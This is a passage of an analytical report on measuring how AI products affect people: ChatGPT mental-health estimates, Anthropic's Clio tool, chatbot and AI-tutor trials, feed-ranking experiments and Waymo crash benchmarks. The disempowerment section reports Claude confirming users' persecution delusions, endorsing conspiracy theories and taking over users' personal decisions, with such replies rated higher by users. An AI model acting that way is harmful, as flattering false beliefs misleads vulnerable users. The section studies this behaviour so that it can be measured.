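ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) applied the 0.15% to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. By the same arithmetic, about 560,000 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people in any large population are in distress.

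OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that small differences in measurement could change them significantly. It noted that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives. But it did not give its classifiers' error rates alongside the estimates, so readers can't correct for those errors.

The improvements OpenAI claims are relative. A 65% fall could mean that inadequate replies went from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI didn't say which. ABC7 Bay Area reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines and similar resources 9% of the time. That figure seems to come from the new model's 91% score on a deliberately difficult set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, so it doesn't describe ordinary use.

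Because OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its replies, the clinicians provided a more independent check. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found smaller falls than OpenAI had measured in real use. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult cases, while OpenAI compared it with the August version of GPT-5 in real use.

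The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so this is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to make an improvement look smaller, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the new model was better, provided that the clinicians didn't know which model had written each reply. But it limits how precisely anyone can state the rate of bad replies. If experts disagree about a quarter of difficult cases, a classifier can't meaningfully be 99% accurate on those cases, because there is no settled answer to compare it with.

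OpenAI has since changed what it monitors more than what it reports. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses risk that builds up over several conversations. A specially trained model writes short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use if a serious concern comes up later. OpenAI reports that in tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Graders gave the notes 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false note could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

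Neither the May update nor OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gave new prevalence figures. The February update put weekly users at more than 900 million. That number had passed a billion by September, when OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced a public set of test conversations built with more than 80 mental-health professionals. If 0.15% of users still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, that would now be 1.5 million people a week, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the share has changed.

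### Learning from conversations without reading them

Somebody has to read a person's conversation to decide whether that person needs help. A company that only wants to know what is happening in general can avoid most of this reading. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for the purpose, which *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin and colleagues, introduced. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how an attacker might extract private information from Clio, describes its main steps:

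1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, for example of what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
2. The program groups similar descriptions into clusters, which a language model summarises.
3. It removes clusters that contain too few conversations or users, for instance fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A language model grades each summary for privacy, from 1 if it contains names or other direct identifiers to 5 if it contains only general details.

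The original tool also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, which makes them easier to browse. Without seeing any student's work, an analyst might learn that many students ask for help with chemistry homework.

Rao and colleagues note that Tamkin and colleagues describe this approach as a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about one medicine in one of every 100,000 conversations. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten examples, too few to meet a minimum cluster size of 50. The company could examine five million conversations or lower the minimum. But if a cluster could contain only ten people who share an unusual illness, an acquaintance might recognise one of them.

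An analyst who sees only a summary also has trouble checking its accuracy. Anthropic researchers who used Clio noticed that its summaries didn't always match the conversations perfectly. One sensible compromise is to let a few authorised people open a small sample of conversations when a summary suggests serious harm, and to record which ones they open.

### When people hand over their judgement

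In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study what they call disempowerment, a harm that users might not complain about, in which people lose touch with reality or with their own values. They looked for signs of it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and measured the potential for three kinds of disempowerment.

Reality distortion potential arises when a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of being watched and persecuted, sometimes writing "CONFIRMED". Value judgement distortion potential arises when users hand over moral judgements, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting Claude's verdict without thinking it through. Action distortion potential arises when users hand over decisions that depend on their values.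 Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest and tell them how many hours to wait before sending it.

A small, cheap model first removed conversations with no bearing on these questions, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from none to severe. Reality distortion potential was the kind most often graded severe, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were each graded severe less often, but still in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

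The rates differ widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly talks to Claude about their marriage.

The researchers checked their classifiers against human labels. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of the human's, and the first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. That check isn't very strict for rates this low, because a classifier can be within one level on a four-level scale and still grade a moderate case as severe. If it wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. One classifier, meant to find users who treated Claude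 as a master, also flagged users who had made Claude call *them* master. The published margins of error cover only sampling error, and Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as precise.

The most useful finding for product companies comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The ratings were for whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies. Still, a company that watched only its approval ratings would have had no warning of this problem.

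Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers applied the same classifiers to every month, so a change in the monitor can't explain the rise. A change in who gives ratings could explain it, as could users becoming more willing to confide in Claude.

A conversation's potential for harm doesn't prove that harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls what patients can take and much of what they understand about their own health. Doctors therefore have the power to override patients' wishes, but most patients are better off having a doctor. Similarly, a man who asks Claude to write to his estranged sister may send exactly what he would have wanted to say, but the classifier can't detect this because the transcript doesn't include his values.

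The researchers looked for signs that users had acted on a false belief or regretted what they did. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but no signs of actual distortion in value judgements. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships over conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of those who adopted such beliefs still held them. Conversations with signs of regret got lower ratings than average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs got higher ones, presumably because these users didn't know their beliefs were false.

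Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely minimum, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false flags inflate the rates.

### Detecting drift

Lenders met the problem of drift long before chatbots existed. A bank that built a credit-scoring model on one group of applicants needs to know whether today's applicants still resemble them. A common tool for this is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into groups by score, compares each group's share now with its share when the bank built the model, and adds up

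PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose the shares of applicants in the low, middle and high groups were 50%, 30% and 20%, and are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The low group contributes (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50), or 0.022. The middle group contributes nothing, and the high group contributes (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.041. The total is about 0.06. Growing and shrinking groups both add to the index, so they can't cancel out.

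By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means serious change. So a bank would not normally worry about a PSI of 0.06, even though the high group has grown by half.

The rule ignores the number of applicants. With ten groups and only 100 applicants in each period, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.18 on average. With a million applicants, a PSI of 0.06 is certainly a real change, though it may not matter. The index is also nearly useless for detecting rare harms. If the share of chatbot users planning suicide doubled from 0.15% to 0.30%, the PSI would be only about 0.001.

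The index also can't measure whether the model's predictions are still accurate. In a recession, a bank may get the same kinds of applicants while more of them fail to repay. Medical AI has a similar problem, so a hospital should test separately whether its patients or images have changed and whether the system has become less accurate. The first test is easier to run because only the second needs cases in which doctors have confirmed the right answer.

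Suppose a hospital's system for reading X-rays was 90% accurate at launch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 250 confirmed cases. At 50 cases a month, that takes five months. If the hospital wants to test every month, it must require stronger evidence at each check to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. This method, called sequential testing, is also used in A/B tests.

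A hospital can save doctors' time by using a test that detects changes in the images to decide when doctors should confirm more cases. Doctors should still check a small random sample when the test finds nothing, because accuracy can fall without any visible change in the images. Some successful warnings will also look like errors. If a system warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse prevents it, the warning will appear in the records as a false alarm.

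Monitoring tools also change. OpenAI warned that its future estimates might not be directly comparable with those from October 2025, because its definitions and methods were still developing. A company that replaces a classifier should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the results comes from users' behaviour or from the new classifier.

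### What nobody sees

OpenAI's estimates cover ChatGPT, and Sharma and colleagues studied only Anthropic's own consumer service. The same models run inside other companies' toys, shopping assistants and therapy apps. According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, a model developer learns how people are using its model in such a product only if the product company monitors use or hears about it from customers, and then passes the information on. Privacy law can prevent a company from sharing logs without consent, and promises to business customers may too.

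OpenAI can scan the traffic from a talking toy bear that uses its service. If the toymaker runs a downloaded model instead, the model's developer can't see the conversations. The toymaker could monitor them itself, but a company that sells a few thousand bears is unlikely to employ anyone to read flagged conversations. And if a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot at lunch, a companion app in the evening and a different chatbot at night, each company may see only a moderate user with no obvious problem.

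Even a complete log does not show what happens after the user stops typing. Someone who was given a helpline number may have called it or told nobody. If they never come back, they may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died, and the log looks the same in each case. OpenAI's 65% fall in inadequate replies to people showing signs of suicidal planning describes only what ChatGPT wrote. To find out what happened to those people, somebody would have to contact them or their families, or match their accounts to medical records, which would intrude on their privacy far more than any classifier does.

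## Trials of whether people are better off

If OpenAI contacted the people who had shown signs of suicidal planning, it would learn how they were doing, but not how they would have been doing without ChatGPT. Logs can't show this either, because they contain no data on non-users for comparison.

Comparing heavy users with everyone else doesn't show whether a product helps, because the two groups differ in other ways. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths tutor called Goblins, which an Arizona school district gave to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Goblins may have taught them more, or they may have been keener on maths. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) notes that the best results for learning software often come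 from a small minority who choose to use it heavily, which researchers call the "5 percent problem".

Let Y₁ be a person's score with the product and Y₀ the same person's score without it. Nobody can observe both. The gap between users and non-users is

E[Y₁ | users] − E[Y₀ | non-users] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | users] + (E[Y₀ | users] − E[Y₀ | non-users]).

The first term on the right is the product's effect on its users, and the bracket is the difference that would have existed without the product. Suppose chatbot users average 2.6 on a four-point loneliness scale and non-users average 2.2. If the users would have averaged 2.7 without the chatbot, it has made them slightly less lonely, even though they are still lonelier than non-users.

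In a randomised trial, as in an A/B test, chance decides who gets the product. The bracketed term is then zero, apart from random differences between the groups, so the gap between the groups estimates the product's effect.

Trials need a control group because comparing people with themselves a week earlier doesn't show how much of the change a product caused. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days less lonely than the control group. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the chatbot can't account for the whole decline among its users.

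### What can spoil a trial

When people drop out of a trial, which researchers call attrition, the results can hide harm. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 of 1,000 people lonelier, and 80 of those 100 stop answering surveys. Among the 920 who remain, the chatbot has harmed only 20, or about 2%, although it harmed 10% of the original group. Equal dropout rates in the chatbot and comparison groups are reassuring but don't rule this out, because different kinds of people may leave each group.

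As with a company's A/B tests, a short trial can measure the effect of a product's novelty or end before a slow harm appears. Spillover, where giving a product to one person affects somebody else, is harder to notice. If a pupil with an AI tutor explains the answer to a friend in the control group, the friend learns more too, and the measured effect shrinks.

Researchers can limit this by assigning whole classrooms. But classmates share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together, so each extra pupil adds less information. With m pupils in a classroom and a correlation of ρ between classmates' scores, the variance of the result grows by a factor of about

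1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 37 pupils per classroom and a correlation of 0.14, the factor is about 6. A trial with 1,763 pupils then provides about as much information as one that assigned 290 pupils individually.

A product may affect people who don't use it. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a trial of AI for teachers, in which students found the AI-assisted classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important.

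### Five new feeds on three platforms

Milli and colleagues recorded how people felt about single tweets, but a trial has to run for months to show whether a different feed changes people. In March 2026, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, reported such a trial on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the top 30 to 50 posts in their feeds to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The trial lasted six months around the 2024 US presidential election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives:

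- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that contradict common ideas about Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
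- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

The main finding was that affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one, fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings. That is enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 49th. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would consider a benefit.

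The evidence for this fall is decent but not overwhelming. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. However, the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, and two similar experiments had found falls of 2.1 and 0.96 points.

Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 5,700 in the one before the election and 3,739 in the last. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between the people who dropped out and those who stayed, or in dropout rates between groups, but they could compare only the characteristics they had measured.

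The new rankings did not consistently reduce engagement. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So, at least on desktop computers, X's own ranking wasn't the best at keeping people on X. The team doesn't know why the platforms differed, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

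The researchers found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even the group shown extra news knew no more about current events. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. A company that used this index of user experience as a guardrail might reject both changes, although Add News had one of the two clearest effects on polarisation.

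The other clear effect came from Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening users' experience. A platform could reasonably try that ranking first, but the trial was too small to show that this ranking beats the others. Google's Jigsaw unit, which built the software that scored the posts, also helped pay to test it.

A trial on Bluesky, a smaller social network, had a better result for users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed imitated the engagement-based rankings of large platforms, another reduced the influence of the most extreme accounts, and the third showed the newest posts first.

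After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than those with the chronological one. They also overestimated how much others in their network disliked the other political side. The feed that gave less prominence to extreme accounts contained less toxic content than the engagement-based one, and people said they enjoyed the platform more. Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, says more cautiously that the redesign didn't hurt users' overall experience.

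The two trials may have found different effects on users' experience because the Bluesky feed only showed less of the loudest accounts, whereas Add News and Challenging Stereotypes inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. The Bluesky trial also used a comparison that was easier to beat, the researchers' own imitation of an engagement-based feed, while Stray and colleagues used the actual rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X.

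### Why Facebook and Instagram showed no effect

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tried several changes to Facebook and Instagram. They gave some users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts from others' feeds, and showed a third group fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Those experiments may have changed the wrong thing. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) argues that the effect of a ranking depends on whether it promotes genuine political discussion or demagoguery. A chronological feed isn't designed to promote either. When the paper's experiment moved hostile political posts down users' feeds on X, polarisation fell by 2.1 points within ten days.

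Another explanation is that turning an algorithm off doesn't undo what it has already done. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off.

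This could explain why Meta's users kept their political attitudes, but not the result for polarisation, because neither switch on X affected polarisation. The choice of posts seems to explain that result better.

The effect may also have been too small to detect. Detecting a change of 0.027 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 21,500 people in each group. Surveying people before the trial reduces this number, because researchers can adjust for each person's initial answers. If the initial and final answers have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, that is about 4,100 people per group. A large study that finds no effect may therefore have missed one as small as Stray and colleagues reported.

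### Chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

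The best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers did not randomly assign people to long or short conversations, so this correlation may arise because the chatbot made people lonelier or because lonely people talked to it longer. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps, but this doesn't account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week, that could make someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot.

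The trial did randomise whether people used text or one of two voices, which affected how long they spent with the chatbot. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. A company that adds an expressive voice can therefore expect people to use its chatbot more.

The effect of voice on loneliness is less certain. Fang and colleagues found that voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users, by about 0.03 to 0.04 on a four-point scale, but only after adjusting for time spent. Because the voice changed how much time people spent, this adjustment undermines the randomisation. Six minutes a day is long for a text user but ordinary for someone using the expressive voice, so a text user who chats that long is probably unusually keen or lonely. The same problem affects the finding that people given personal topics ended up slightly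 lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than people who chose their own.

The trial compared versions of ChatGPT with each other and had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people are less lonely with ChatGPT than without it. Average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

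A later trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), included the missing comparison group. Researchers assigned some people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, and others to do an activity that didn't involve AI. They also checked every day that people had done their task, which makes it easier to tell whether the chatbot had no effect or people just didn't use it.

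### Three AI tutors

Schools are convenient for trials because they already group students into classes and test them. Three large trials of AI tutors, published in 2026, produced effects in opposite directions.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. They introduced the topic, had pairs of pupils work with Gemini, and led a class discussion afterwards. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions and gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

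After eight weeks, pupils in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That number is large because it is measured against typical progress in poorer countries, which their figures imply is only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The trial had only 48 classrooms, so the margin of error is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. Stronger pupils gained much more than weaker ones. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

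Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial lessons, some of which used other software. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Pupils could always open Khanmigo with one click, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

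The University of Maryland asked Jing Liu to test its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned the assistant to some of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students in all. Sections with the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than sections of the same course without it, and participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Students who were the first in their family to attend university lost more than twice as much as others.

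| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance assigned | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors |
| How students met the AI | In lessons led by a teacher | As optional help during required practice | As an optional assistant on the course website |
| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | 96% tried it, but most rarely used it | About 15% ever tried it |
| Compared with | Normal maths lessons | Remedial lessons, some with other software | The same or similar courses |
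| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.29 to −0.37 |

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that the Maryland paper's main claims are unsupported at best, partly because so few students used the assistant. A calculation supports this. If the assistant affected only the 15% of students who tried it, a drop of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses would mean those students lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3%. Yet about 40% of them had only one session.

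If the loss is real, most of it must therefore have come about in some other way. Instructors may have changed how they taught, or students may have taken the official assistant as permission to use other chatbots. Chance is also a serious possibility, because a few strict markers among 30 instructors could make a large difference, and the drop across all courses was not significant at the 5% level. Still, the university was deciding whether to offer this assistant, and the trial found no evidence that offering it would help.

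The results in Sierra Leone and Tennessee probably differed partly because pupils in Sierra Leone used the AI in planned lessons, whereas those in Tennessee had to ask for help, which most rarely did. A human teacher doesn't seem to be essential. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors planned the lessons, taught them and set practice problems for students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate courses. These students gained about as much as those with human tutors.

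The tutor's settings also matter. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that guided students rather than giving them answers avoided this harm. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its guiding mode. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most encouraging results came when AI help was part of a system that kept pupils practising until they had mastered a skill.

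The trials also differed in what help students had without the AI being tested. An AI tutor has more room to help where qualified teachers are scarce, as in Sierra Leone, than where pupils already get small-group lessons and other maths software. In the Maryland trial, many students probably used ordinary chatbots whether or not their instructor had the official one, so the trial may have compared one kind of AI help with another.

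A still larger trial supports giving teachers a say in the design. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors created AI tools for their own courses, and their students learned more. Course activity and student satisfaction did not change, so a company that tracked only engagement and ratings would have concluded that the tools had no effect.

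### Trials a company could run itself

A company with a new product can offer it to a random half of the people on a waiting list and compare the two halves before the rest get it. If the product is already available to everyone, the company can invite a random group to use it. Suppose the invitation raises use from 20% to 50% and the average test score by 0.03 standard deviations. If the invitation affects scores only through use, the average effect on the people it persuaded is 0.03 divided by 0.30, or 0.1 standard deviations.

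A company that reports a product's effect on the people who use it should also report the effect of offering it, which is usually smaller. In the Tennessee trial, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14 standard deviations. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, which did not design or run the trial, says in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" that number. That figure is fair for a pupil who takes part all year, but a school deciding whether to adopt the program should expect 0.06 to 0.08.

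Surveys are affordable for large companies. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper to the loneliness trial, reports that each participant received $100, or about $98,000 for 981 people. At that rate, it would cost $1.26 million to pay the roughly 12,600 people needed to detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being. If the company also surveys everyone beforehand, and the first and last answers correlate at 0.8, it needs about 4,500 people and $450,000.

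A toymaker can afford a trial designed to detect a larger effect. If scores on a 50-word naming test have a standard deviation of seven words, the trial needs about 190 children in each group to detect a two-word advantage for a talking bear over picture books. Paying each family $100 and supplying 190 bears at $99 each would cost about $57,000, plus the cost of the books and the staff to test the children.

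A large company can therefore afford to run a trial, but it has reasons not to publish the results. Evidence of harm could help people who are suing the company, and a finding of no effect, which is common, is useless in advertising. A company can also argue that a result is out of date because the model has changed. Gemini's model changed during the Sierra Leone trial, and Google and Fab AI reasonably counted this as part of testing the product as schools would use it.

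If companies publish only their successes, the published results will mislead readers even when each trial is sound. A company that ran 40 trials of useless products would expect about one statistically significant positive result by chance. Registering every trial before it starts makes unpublished results harder to hide. Google's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economic and social trials, shows that 1,637 of the 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone were still in the study at the end. Google says it has registered trials in several other countries and will report on them as they progress, so outsiders can check whether it also publishes disappointing results.

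## Comparing a product's safety record with human performance

Researchers compare the safety record of driverless cars with that of people driving in the same places, rather than running a randomized trial. A trial can randomly assign pupils to an AI tutor, but it can't randomly assign everyone a driverless car might injure. A taxi company could randomly assign passengers to driverless cars or human drivers, but the pedestrians and other motorists around them would belong to neither group. Serious crashes are also so rare that a trial would require hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

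The comparison starts with exposure, which for cars is the number of miles driven. The rate is the number of events, such as injury crashes, divided by the exposure, and the human benchmark is the same rate for human drivers. If a fleet has five injury crashes in 10 million miles, its rate is 0.5 per million miles. If human drivers average two per million, the fleet's rate is a quarter of the benchmark.

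This division is easy to get wrong. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, notes that US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so the right benchmark is 3.3. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 80% more dangerous if it were compared with 1.9.

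### Making the comparison fair

Self-driving cars have to be compared with people driving on similar roads. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where it operates in San Francisco, but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading for both cities. Waymo uses police records from the counties it serves, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crashes are generally more common late at night, so the benchmark is too easy to beat if Waymo's cars drive less at night than people do, and too strict if they drive more.

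The crashes being compared must also be similarly severe, and some common signs of severity mean different things for robotaxis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed federal crash reports from all operators of automated driving systems. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. If researchers count every crash with a towed vehicle as serious, reversing accidents appear to make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for robotaxis as for human drivers. If they count only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no serious reversing accidents remain.

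Robotaxi crashes also have a lower reporting threshold. Under the federal crash-reporting order, operators report many bumps that a human driver would ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, reports that researchers reviewed 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them.

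Human drivers also fail to report crashes that they should. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which would make the true number about 1.47 times the recorded one (1/0.68). Waymo makes this correction to its benchmark for injury crashes. Without it, the company's 82% reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two benchmarks too low and makes its cars look worse by comparison.

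### How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

Let r be the human death rate per mile. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would expect rn deaths in n miles. If deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below r, a record without deaths must be long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

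e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

This is the rule of three with miles in place of tests. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs about 250 million miles. But American roads have become safer, which raises the requirement. NHTSA (2026) estimates the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the rate at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million.

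Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so even a record with no deaths would fall slightly short of the newest requirement of 294 million miles. A single death raises the requirement to about 465 million miles. Even a fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 294 million miles, and would then need to drive further to pass the test.

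The national rate is only a rough guide here, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts the people killed rather than the vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes on the kinds of streets where it operates, but it hasn't yet reported how its own record compares. It says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant answer.

Injury and airbag crashes come first because they are far more common. At the benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would need only about 800,000 miles without one to pass the same test. Airbag crashes have the further advantage that a sensor sets off the airbag, so nobody has to decide whether a sore neck counts as an injury.

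A fall in injuries doesn't guarantee a fall in deaths, since a system could avoid the usual city collisions and still fail to avoid rare high-speed ones. Waymo has tried to address this by simulating reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but Waymo built the simulation, which covered only kinds of crashes that humans cause.

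### Waymo's record

The table compares Waymo's crashes through June 2026 with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts follow from the crash reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect chance variation but not errors in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
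| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The 95% reduction in the top row is the least certain figure. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get one in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 91%, which would still be large.

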